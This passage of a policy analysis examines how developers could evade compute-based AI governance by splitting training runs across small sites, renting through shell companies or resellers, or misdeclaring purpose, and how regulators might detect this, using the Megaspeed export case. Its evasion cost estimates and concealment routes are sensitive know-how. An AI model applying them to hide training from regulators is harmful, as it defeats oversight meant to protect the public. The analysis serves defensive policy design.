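| 10^25 operations | $31 million | The EU's AI Act |
| 10^26 operations | $3.8 billion | California's SB 53 |

The cost rises more than a hundredfold between the last two rows, because efficiency falls steeply when training is spread across thousands of small sites. After 10^26 operations, the model would be only about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a single well-equipped data centre.

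These figures are uncertain, especially for the largest run. The experiments behind them used at most 16 sites and models with at most 16 billion weights, and the estimates extrapolate to models up to 300 times larger. Better methods could lower the costs, while hardware failures or a shortage of training data could raise them. The paper concludes that evasion on this scale is technically possible but currently unattractive.

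Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. The cost estimates suggest that his conclusion goes too far for now. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change how developers can arrange their chips but do not reduce the number they need. A developer still has to rent or buy thousands of chips from a supplier.

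### Counting linked sites together

A regulator could treat separate sites as one cluster when they work on the same job, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a link. Sites using DiLoCo may need only about one gigabit per second between them, so they would fall outside the 2023 AI order's definition, which required a single site and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. A run that synchronises every hour or two may not clearly meet the November 2026 rule's test for linked sites either.

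A definition broad enough to include every slow connection would cover many businesses that simply keep data in two places. A narrower rule could cover only sites training the same model, but to apply it a provider would need to know what was happening at the other site. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the provider could look at how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses. But INTELLECT-1's machines communicated only once every 38 minutes, so a provider would have less of a pattern to recognise, and a developer might disguise what remained. Kryś and colleagues conclude that providers would struggle to detect split runs without sharing information.

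### Matching customer lists between rivals

If the five providers in the example compared their records, they would find the same customer on every list and could add up the total. This would catch both kinds of split without a low rate threshold or the need to work out whether the sites were communicating.

Competition law makes such sharing risky. Companies that know one another's customers and how much each customer buys can more easily divide the market or keep prices high. The cloud market is already concentrated, so regulators would be even more wary. Egan and Heim therefore want the Commerce Department to work with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on guidance about what providers may share. They say Congress could also pass a law to protect the arrangement.

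Cybersecurity provides a partial precedent for letting compute providers compare customer lists. In 2014 the two American competition authorities said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption for such sharing the next year. But a list of a company's largest customers reveals far more about its business than a warning about a hacker's methods does. Banking is a closer precedent. Since 2001, American law has let banks share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and has protected them from lawsuits for doing so. However, the banks already suspect those customers, whereas compute providers would have to compare lists before they had reason to suspect anyone.

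Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique that could limit what the providers reveal. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

Each provider scrambles the registration numbers of its large customers with a secret key and sends the results to the other. Each then scrambles the other's entries a second time with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same code on each. The providers then compare the codes. Each learns which of its own customers also rent from the other provider and how long the other's list is, but cannot unscramble the remaining entries.

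More elaborate versions can add up figures attached to the matching entries. Five providers could then find out that one customer's total had reached 10^26 operations without revealing to each other how much each had sold it.

A provider would still learn from a match that its customer also rents from a rival, and could use that in negotiations. Most customers on both lists will have done nothing wrong. A neutral organisation could run the comparison and tell no provider about matches below the threshold. The Stored Communications Act would not stop the providers from comparing their records, but the organisation would again come into conflict with the act if it passed the results to the government.

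The providers would also have to decide which customers to list. A minimum of 10^25 operations a year would cover any customer that spent more than about $16 million a year renting H100s at two dollars per chip-hour, but it would miss a run of 10^26 operations divided equally among eleven providers. A lower minimum would catch that run but put more ordinary businesses on the lists.

The method finds only identical entries, so it fails if one buyer rents through several companies. It also fails if an important provider does not take part. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

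### Other ways to catch a split run

If a developer uses its own hardware, a regulator has no provider lists to match. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates six other measures against such developers. The ratings are the author's judgements, not results from tests.

| Measure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
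| Traffic monitoring by internet companies | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| A threshold for memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Traffic monitoring scores badly because most internet traffic is encrypted and the training sites may exchange no more data than a household. It would also burden every internet user. *The Closing Window* (2026) is slightly more optimistic and suggests that internet companies could look for suspicious transfers, but it acknowledges that a competent developer might hide them.

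The memory threshold would make it harder to use many small clusters. A cluster with little memory can hold only a small model, unless the developer splits the model across sites, which requires more communication. The paper estimates that counting memory would raise the cost of an unregistered run of 10^25 operations by about half. Most research workstations would remain exempt.

Whistleblowing is promising because a developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report the developer. America's financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls, but it would not cover someone who reported an unauthorised training run on lawfully purchased chips.

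Investigators could also trace spending. A private company would find it hard to hide purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and inspecting one site might lead investigators to the others. A government hiding its own project, however, could control both the money and the staff. The paper rates three of the six measures, including whistleblower rewards, as less effective against states than against private developers.

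### Capable models below the threshold

*The Closing Window* points out that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Splitting a run between providers undermines the first condition, and better training methods undermine the second even if every provider counts compute perfectly and no developer tries to hide its training.

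Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, developed this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can improve a finished model in ways that add little to its training compute.

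Better algorithms have the broadest effect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the AI order set its threshold, would take about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026. A developer training for 90 days would then need about 1,200 H100s instead of 38,000 and would spend roughly $5 million.

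DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check on that rate. Training it took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. Yet V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall almost sevenfold over that period. V3's training compute was far below the American threshold and also below the EU's.

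Distillation, or training a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, saves more compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to improve several smaller models that other companies had released. After this training, one with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several reasoning tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, its training took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than 1/60,000 of the threshold.

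Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, creates a similar gap. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards a developer's total, but a provider knows only what the customer did on the provider's own chips. If the customer fine-tunes a downloaded model, the provider's records don't include the compute used to train the original.

### How defenders of thresholds reply

Al Ramiah and colleagues' first answer is to revise the threshold regularly, as Egan and Heim proposed. They would give that job to an expert panel. In the EU, the AI Act already lets the Commission revise the threshold quickly, without a new law. The panel could give models a broad set of tests and lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. Because the tests are still imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a wide safety margin.

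Defenders also say that a threshold is useful even if it misses many capable models. Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, to appear first in models trained with the most compute. A developer can distil a strong model only after someone has trained one. Officials who know about the largest runs could therefore learn of a danger before it spreads to smaller developers. This is a convincing reason to monitor the largest runs, but doing so would not show officials who trains the smaller models later.

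Regulators can also set more than one threshold. The 2023 AI order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such models might be dangerous at a much smaller size. Heim and colleagues suggest considering the training data, model design and training method as well as the amount of compute. A provider cannot see most of these details without reading code or data, so the developer would have to declare them.

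The general threshold would have to fall by about two-thirds every year to keep covering the same capability. Lowering it would bring in more customers and make split runs easier. Hiding 10^26 operations in small unregistered clusters would cost an estimated $3.8 billion, but hiding 10^25 would cost $31 million, which many companies and most governments could afford.

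## How false declarations, shell companies and resellers defeat identity checks

Comparing customer lists will not expose a developer that rents from each provider through a different company. A customer can lie about who it is, who will finally use the compute, or what the compute is for. Different records could expose each lie:

| False statement | Example | Records that could expose it | Who holds them |
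|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | A blacklisted company rents through a new company with a clean name | Company registers, ownership filings, directors' passports, the source of payments | Governments, banks and the firms that set up companies |
| Who finally uses the compute | A cloud company says it serves local businesses but sublets to a company that the law bars | Subletting contracts, invoices, log-in addresses | Mostly the reseller |
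| What the compute is for | A social media company says it is ranking videos but is training a language model | Chip-hours, cluster readings, job records, code | The provider and the customer |

When banks open an account, they check mostly for lies about identity. A company can give its true name, owners and address and still lie about its tenants or its plans.

### Companies that hide their owners

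A shell company has no business of its own and exists to hold assets or sign contracts. Most shells are lawful. They complicate identity checks because the name and registration number on the contract are valid. A provider can find out who controls the company only if someone recorded that person truthfully.

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes a field experiment that provides the best evidence on how often identity checks fail. Posing as consultants who wanted a company and preferred to keep their names confidential, the researchers sent about 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 180 countries. International standards require such firms to identify the client, normally from a certified copy of a passport. The researchers varied the emails at random. Some mentioned the standards, some offered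 extra money for confidentiality, and some gave the consultant a background that suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. To get an offer of an untraceable company, a customer would have had to approach about eight firms on average in rich countries, compared with about 25 in tax havens. Mentioning the standards made little difference, but offering extra money made firms less likely to ask for certified documents.

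These percentages leave out the many firms that never answered, some of which may have been refusing. The researchers also stopped before buying anything, so a few firms might have asked for documents later. Still, outside pressure may have done more to change firms' behaviour than knowing the rules, which had little effect. Rich countries had spent years pressing the tax havens to enforce the standards, and the tax havens had a better record.

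Governments have tried to solve the problem with registers of beneficial owners. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which removed more than 99% of the companies the act had covered. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still have to report, and they can leave out American owners. A developer can therefore rent chips through a new Delaware company whose owner appears in no federal register. A cloud provider can ask for the owner's name, but it has no official record to check the answer against.

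The full register would not have helped cloud providers much anyway, because the act gave access to officials and, with the customer's consent, to banks. Singapore also keeps its central register of company controllers closed to the public, so a data centre in Malaysia cannot use it to check a Singapore tenant. Britain's register is public, but for years nobody verified the entries. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that it listed more than 4,000 owners as under the age of two. Britain began requiring proof of identity only in November 2025.

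American export controls have a similar weakness, because the Entity List applies only to the companies named on it. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's new subsidiary is not automatically restricted, although a careful supplier would treat the ownership as a warning.

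Sometimes the seller knows who the buyer really is. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, pleaded guilty to supplying a Chinese military university on the Entity List and agreed to pay about $140 million. The university bought under the alias Central South CAD Center. Some of Cadence's staff in China knew who the customer was, so asking for more documents would not have stopped the sales.

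### Megaspeed

Lies about the final user are harder to detect because the company that signs the contract may be a real business with real customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the most prominent suspected case, although nobody has proved that it broke the law.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split from the Chinese games company 7Road in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. In December Bloomberg put its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion or more. By November 2026, reports cited by Johnson put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. These figures may measure different things, since a deal can include chips that have not arrived. Even $2 billion would buy about 44,000 chips at an assumed $45,000 each, including servers, which is more than the 38,000 in the earlier example of a frontier training run.

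Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. But CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) identifies Megaspeed's former chief executive as its controlling shareholder, and The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes her as a Chinese businesswoman. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) traces a complex network of companies connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment.

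A bank's ownership check would have recorded Megaspeed's controlling shareholder. Under the headquarters test in American export rules, however, Nvidia's sales depend on whether Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Neither a Chinese shareholder nor past state investment is enough to make a Singapore company Chinese under that test.

Press reports often merge two allegations about Chinese users: that chips were sent to China without a licence, which would have broken American export law, and that chips were kept in South-East Asia and rented to Chinese companies, which was widely considered lawful until November 2026. The best-known alleged user is Alibaba, for which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix reportedly operated chips in Johor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), Alibaba says its Singapore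 subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, never diverted restricted chips. This denial doesn't address whether Alibaba rented them.

Several companies had a chance to check Megaspeed. Nvidia visited its sites and said in 2025 that it had found no sign of diversion. A visit can confirm that chips are in the building, but not who is using them over a network. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's directory still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner in late November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

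JPMorgan and Citigroup lent $2.8 billion in 2025 to a data centre operator whose customers included Megaspeed, according to Campbell's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. A lender can check its borrower thoroughly without learning who uses the computers in the borrower's buildings.

Less is public about what the landlords checked. They could see equipment arrive and measure the power it drew, but they had no routine way to identify Megaspeed's own customers. Before November 2026, American export rules also gave them little reason to ask who those customers were.

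American officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

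Accounts differ on why the blacklisting took another 17 months, which is long enough for five consecutive 90-day training runs. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Commerce stopped its inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarises reports that Commerce paused after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, adds that four departments had wanted the company blacklisted for months, but the decision was Commerce's.

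On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, which means officials will normally refuse licences to supply them. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny points out, does not state that any diversion occurred, or which chips or sites were involved.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys American and local law on shipments of advanced technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It has hired outside lawyers to investigate the press reports, which it says lack verifiable evidence. No criminal charges against it were public when the US Commerce Department blacklisted it.

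Four of the seven names on the list, MSFusion, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex, would not appear in a search for "Megaspeed". A provider that checked only the best-known name could have accepted any of them. Now that all seven are on the list, a simple search will catch them, but it will not catch a company created later.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The November 2026 rule also has an exemption that depends on what a customer uses compute for, which is hard to check. A data centre needs a licence to supply more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies, unless the companies use it for "commercial recommender systems", which choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples of exempt users, and argues that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

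The exemption makes commercial sense, because a Chinese shopping site with customers in Indonesia needs computers near them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have the best claim to it because they run some of the world's largest recommender systems. But they also train large language models, so they are among the most important companies to monitor.

A provider could once have distinguished the two uses fairly easily. Older recommender systems store a list of numbers for every user and product and spend much of their time looking those numbers up, so they need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. Newer ones increasingly resemble language models. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai et al., Meta, 2024) describes a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that processes a user's past actions much as a language model processes words. It reports that the recommender's quality improved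 steadily with training compute, up to about the scale of GPT-3. Readings from the chips may therefore show that a customer is training a large model without showing what kind.

The size of the customer's business provides a rough check. A provider can estimate how many chips it needs to serve its users:

chips = daily users × requests per user × operations per request ÷ daily operations per chip

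Suppose a video app has 100 million daily users who each make 200 requests a day, and each request takes 10^12 operations. An H100 at 34% utilisation performs about 2.9 × 10^19 operations a day, so the app needs about 690 chips on average. It might need twice as many at busy times, and more to retrain the system on new data. If the company rents 10,000 chips, the provider should ask what it uses the rest for.

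The customer supplies most of these numbers and could exaggerate them. The provider can test the claim by counting requests from outside and measuring how much computing a sample of them requires. It can also compare the number of users with public estimates of the app's audience.

But a customer who really runs a recommender can still have chips free for other work. Suppose the app needs 10,000 chips at its evening peak, and half of them are free for eight hours each night. Using those chips for training during those hours would provide about 4.4 × 10^24 operations over 90 days, a third more than DeepSeek used to train V3. The customer's statement would still be mostly true.

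Commerce could require exempt customers to use a separate cluster and let the provider inspect their job records. An independent engineer could examine the code, and the chips could then confirm through attestation that they were running the approved software. The engineer would have to approve updates often, because companies constantly change their recommenders. The rule could also limit how much spare capacity an exempt customer may keep, but that would penalise businesses whose demand falls at night.

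For now, the check depends largely on what the data centre knows. The rule's summary requires "robust due diligence" and mentions customers' ownership and control, but not how to verify customers' purpose. The licence requirement applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of a restricted use. An operator with a signed declaration and no reason to doubt it might escape blame even if the declaration is false, so it has little incentive to investigate further.

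### What made banks comply

Banks have faced the same temptation to accept convenient answers, and their record suggests that written rules change little until someone enforces them. In 1985 the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 for failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transfers, most of them with Swiss banks. The fine was small, but it showed that regulators had begun to read the records, and dozens of other banks soon admitted violations. Within a year, Crocker National Bank had paid $2.25 million and Bank of America $4.75 million.

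Enforcement did not permanently solve the problem. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored between 2018 and 2024 while holding down its compliance budget. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. TD had the staff, rules and regulators that compute providers lack, but it still treated the checks as a cost to control.

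Even banks that comply produce far more reports than officials can use. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank said law enforcement had followed up on about 4% of its suspicious activity reports. Europol estimated in 2016 that European authorities confiscated only about 1% of criminal profits.

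These numbers do not measure how many criminals the checks deter, and they come partly from an industry that wants fewer obligations. They are also a poor guide to how checks on compute customers would work, because officials could read every report on a few hundred customers, even though they cannot investigate 4.6 million reports. The banks' incentives are a better parallel, because a compute provider also earns money from the customers it is supposed to check.

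### Making resellers answer for their customers

Each company in a chain of resellers can truthfully say it checked its direct customer. The chipmaker checked the server company, the server company checked the cloud operator, and the cloud operator checked a tenant that sublets to someone else. The 2024 draft covered only the part of the chain that began with an American provider, so it would have missed an independent cloud company such as Megaspeed.

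Banking offers a stronger model. Many foreign banks use accounts at American banks to handle dollar payments for their own customers, whom the American banks never meet. Since 2001, American officials have been able to demand a foreign bank's records related to such an account. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the demand, the American bank must close the account within ten business days.

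A similar rule for compute could require every reseller to record its large customers and produce the records on request. A reseller that didn't comply would lose access to future chips or rented capacity. This threat should work well on a company that needs new chips every year, but it would do little to deter one that has already bought all it wants. Local privacy law may also forbid the reseller to hand over the records.

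A government could shorten the chain instead. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Washington steers Chinese customers towards the largest American cloud companies, which have more to lose than a small reseller. Officials would have fewer providers to supervise, but Chinese companies would get more computing power. Rhodium Group estimates that the ratio of installed computing power in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies would fall from a peak of seven in 2027 to between three and five by 2030. Under strict enforcement, which would include ending sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the ratio would be between five and 17.

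### Audits, penalties and informants

An independent auditor could test the statements in a reseller's files by matching invoices to bank payments, comparing log-in addresses with the claimed users, and contacting some of those users directly. But auditors have an incentive to be lenient when the company they examine pays them. In 2014 the consulting firm PwC paid $25 million to settle New York's claim that, at a Japanese bank's request, it had softened a report on the bank's dealings with sanctioned countries. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and billing the provider for the audit.

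Penalties matter most when companies expect officials to find violations. The Departments of Commerce and Justice said that prosecutors under President Trump had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Those cases may deter smugglers, but a false statement about who uses a chip in a lawful data centre leaves fewer traces than a missing server. The law should punish the customer for such a lie as well as the provider for ignoring it, because otherwise the customer, who knows the truth, risks little more than losing the contract.

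Current and former employees are well placed to expose all three kinds of falsehood. An accountant knows who pays the bills, a support engineer knows whose staff call for help, and a researcher knows what the model does. Rewards would encourage them to come forward, but only if someone acts on what they report. At Danske Bank's Estonian branch, a manager warned his superiors in 2013 about customers with hidden owners, including British shell companies, but the branch kept serving such customers for about two more years. Informants should therefore be able to report directly to a regulator and have legal protection in the country where they work.

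The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act could reward people who report lies told to obtain controlled chips, but not people who report that an American developer lied to an American provider about a training run.

### Nvidia's request for customer lists

Nvidia has reportedly asked cloud companies that buy its chips for lists of their customers. These lists could help show who is using the chips, which site visits and location software don't. Because Nvidia supplies so many providers, it could also notice when one buyer rents from several of them.

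The lists would be only as reliable as the providers' own checks. A shell company would appear under a name that raises no suspicion, and a reseller's list might name another reseller instead of the final user. Nvidia would do better to ask for the beneficial owners and each customer's share of the chips, and to have someone verify a sample.

Cloud companies have good reasons to resist giving Nvidia their customer lists. Nvidia invests in some of their competitors and decides who gets scarce chips first, so a customer list could help it favour one provider over another. The Justice Department has also opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, according to a caption in Johnson's report. A neutral organisation could hold the lists and tell Nvidia only whether it had found a problem.

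The Stored Communications Act would let a provider share its customer list with Nvidia, but not routinely with the government. If Nvidia then passed the list to the Commerce Department, a court might see this as circumventing the act, especially if the government had asked Nvidia to collect the lists. Congress could resolve this by stating what suppliers may collect and when officials may see it.

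### Whether a few large customers make deep checks affordable

A regulator interested only in the largest users of compute could send investigators to visit each one, which a bank cannot do for every business that opens an account. Suppose a thorough investigation costs $250,000, more than 50 times the highest cost per review in the bank survey that i2Coalition cited. It might include visits to the customer's offices, interviews with its owners, a search of registers in several countries, and a review of its contracts and bank records. Investigating 200 customers a year would cost $50 million, a tiny fraction of what American banks spend on preventing financial crime.

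The cost would also be small for each customer. It would add about 0.15% to the price of a training run that uses $165 million of chip time. It would be more noticeable, at about 2%, for a customer just below the November rule's threshold who spends about $13 million a year.

Resellers would raise the total cost. If each of the 200 customers sublet to 20 others and all of them needed the same investigation, the total would reach about $1 billion. The regulator could save most of that by investigating only subtenants that rent enough chips to matter, if it could identify those that split their orders between several names.

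The Megaspeed case suggests that cost is not the main obstacle to checking customers. Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers, and a $250,000 investigation would have cost just over 0.01% of a $2 billion order. Nvidia did make checks, but a seller that finds a serious problem loses the sale. This conflict of interest is worse when a seller has few customers, because each is worth so much. The government should therefore choose the investigators and charge the seller or customer a fee, so that the investigators' income does not depend on a clean result.

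Such an investigation should be able to establish who owns a customer, at least if foreign registers and banks cooperate. It would identify the final users only if the reseller had kept honest records, and it could check the declared purpose only on the day of the visit. A new tenant can arrive a week later and a cluster can switch tasks within minutes, so the provider would have to keep monitoring log-ins, payments and workloads between investigations.
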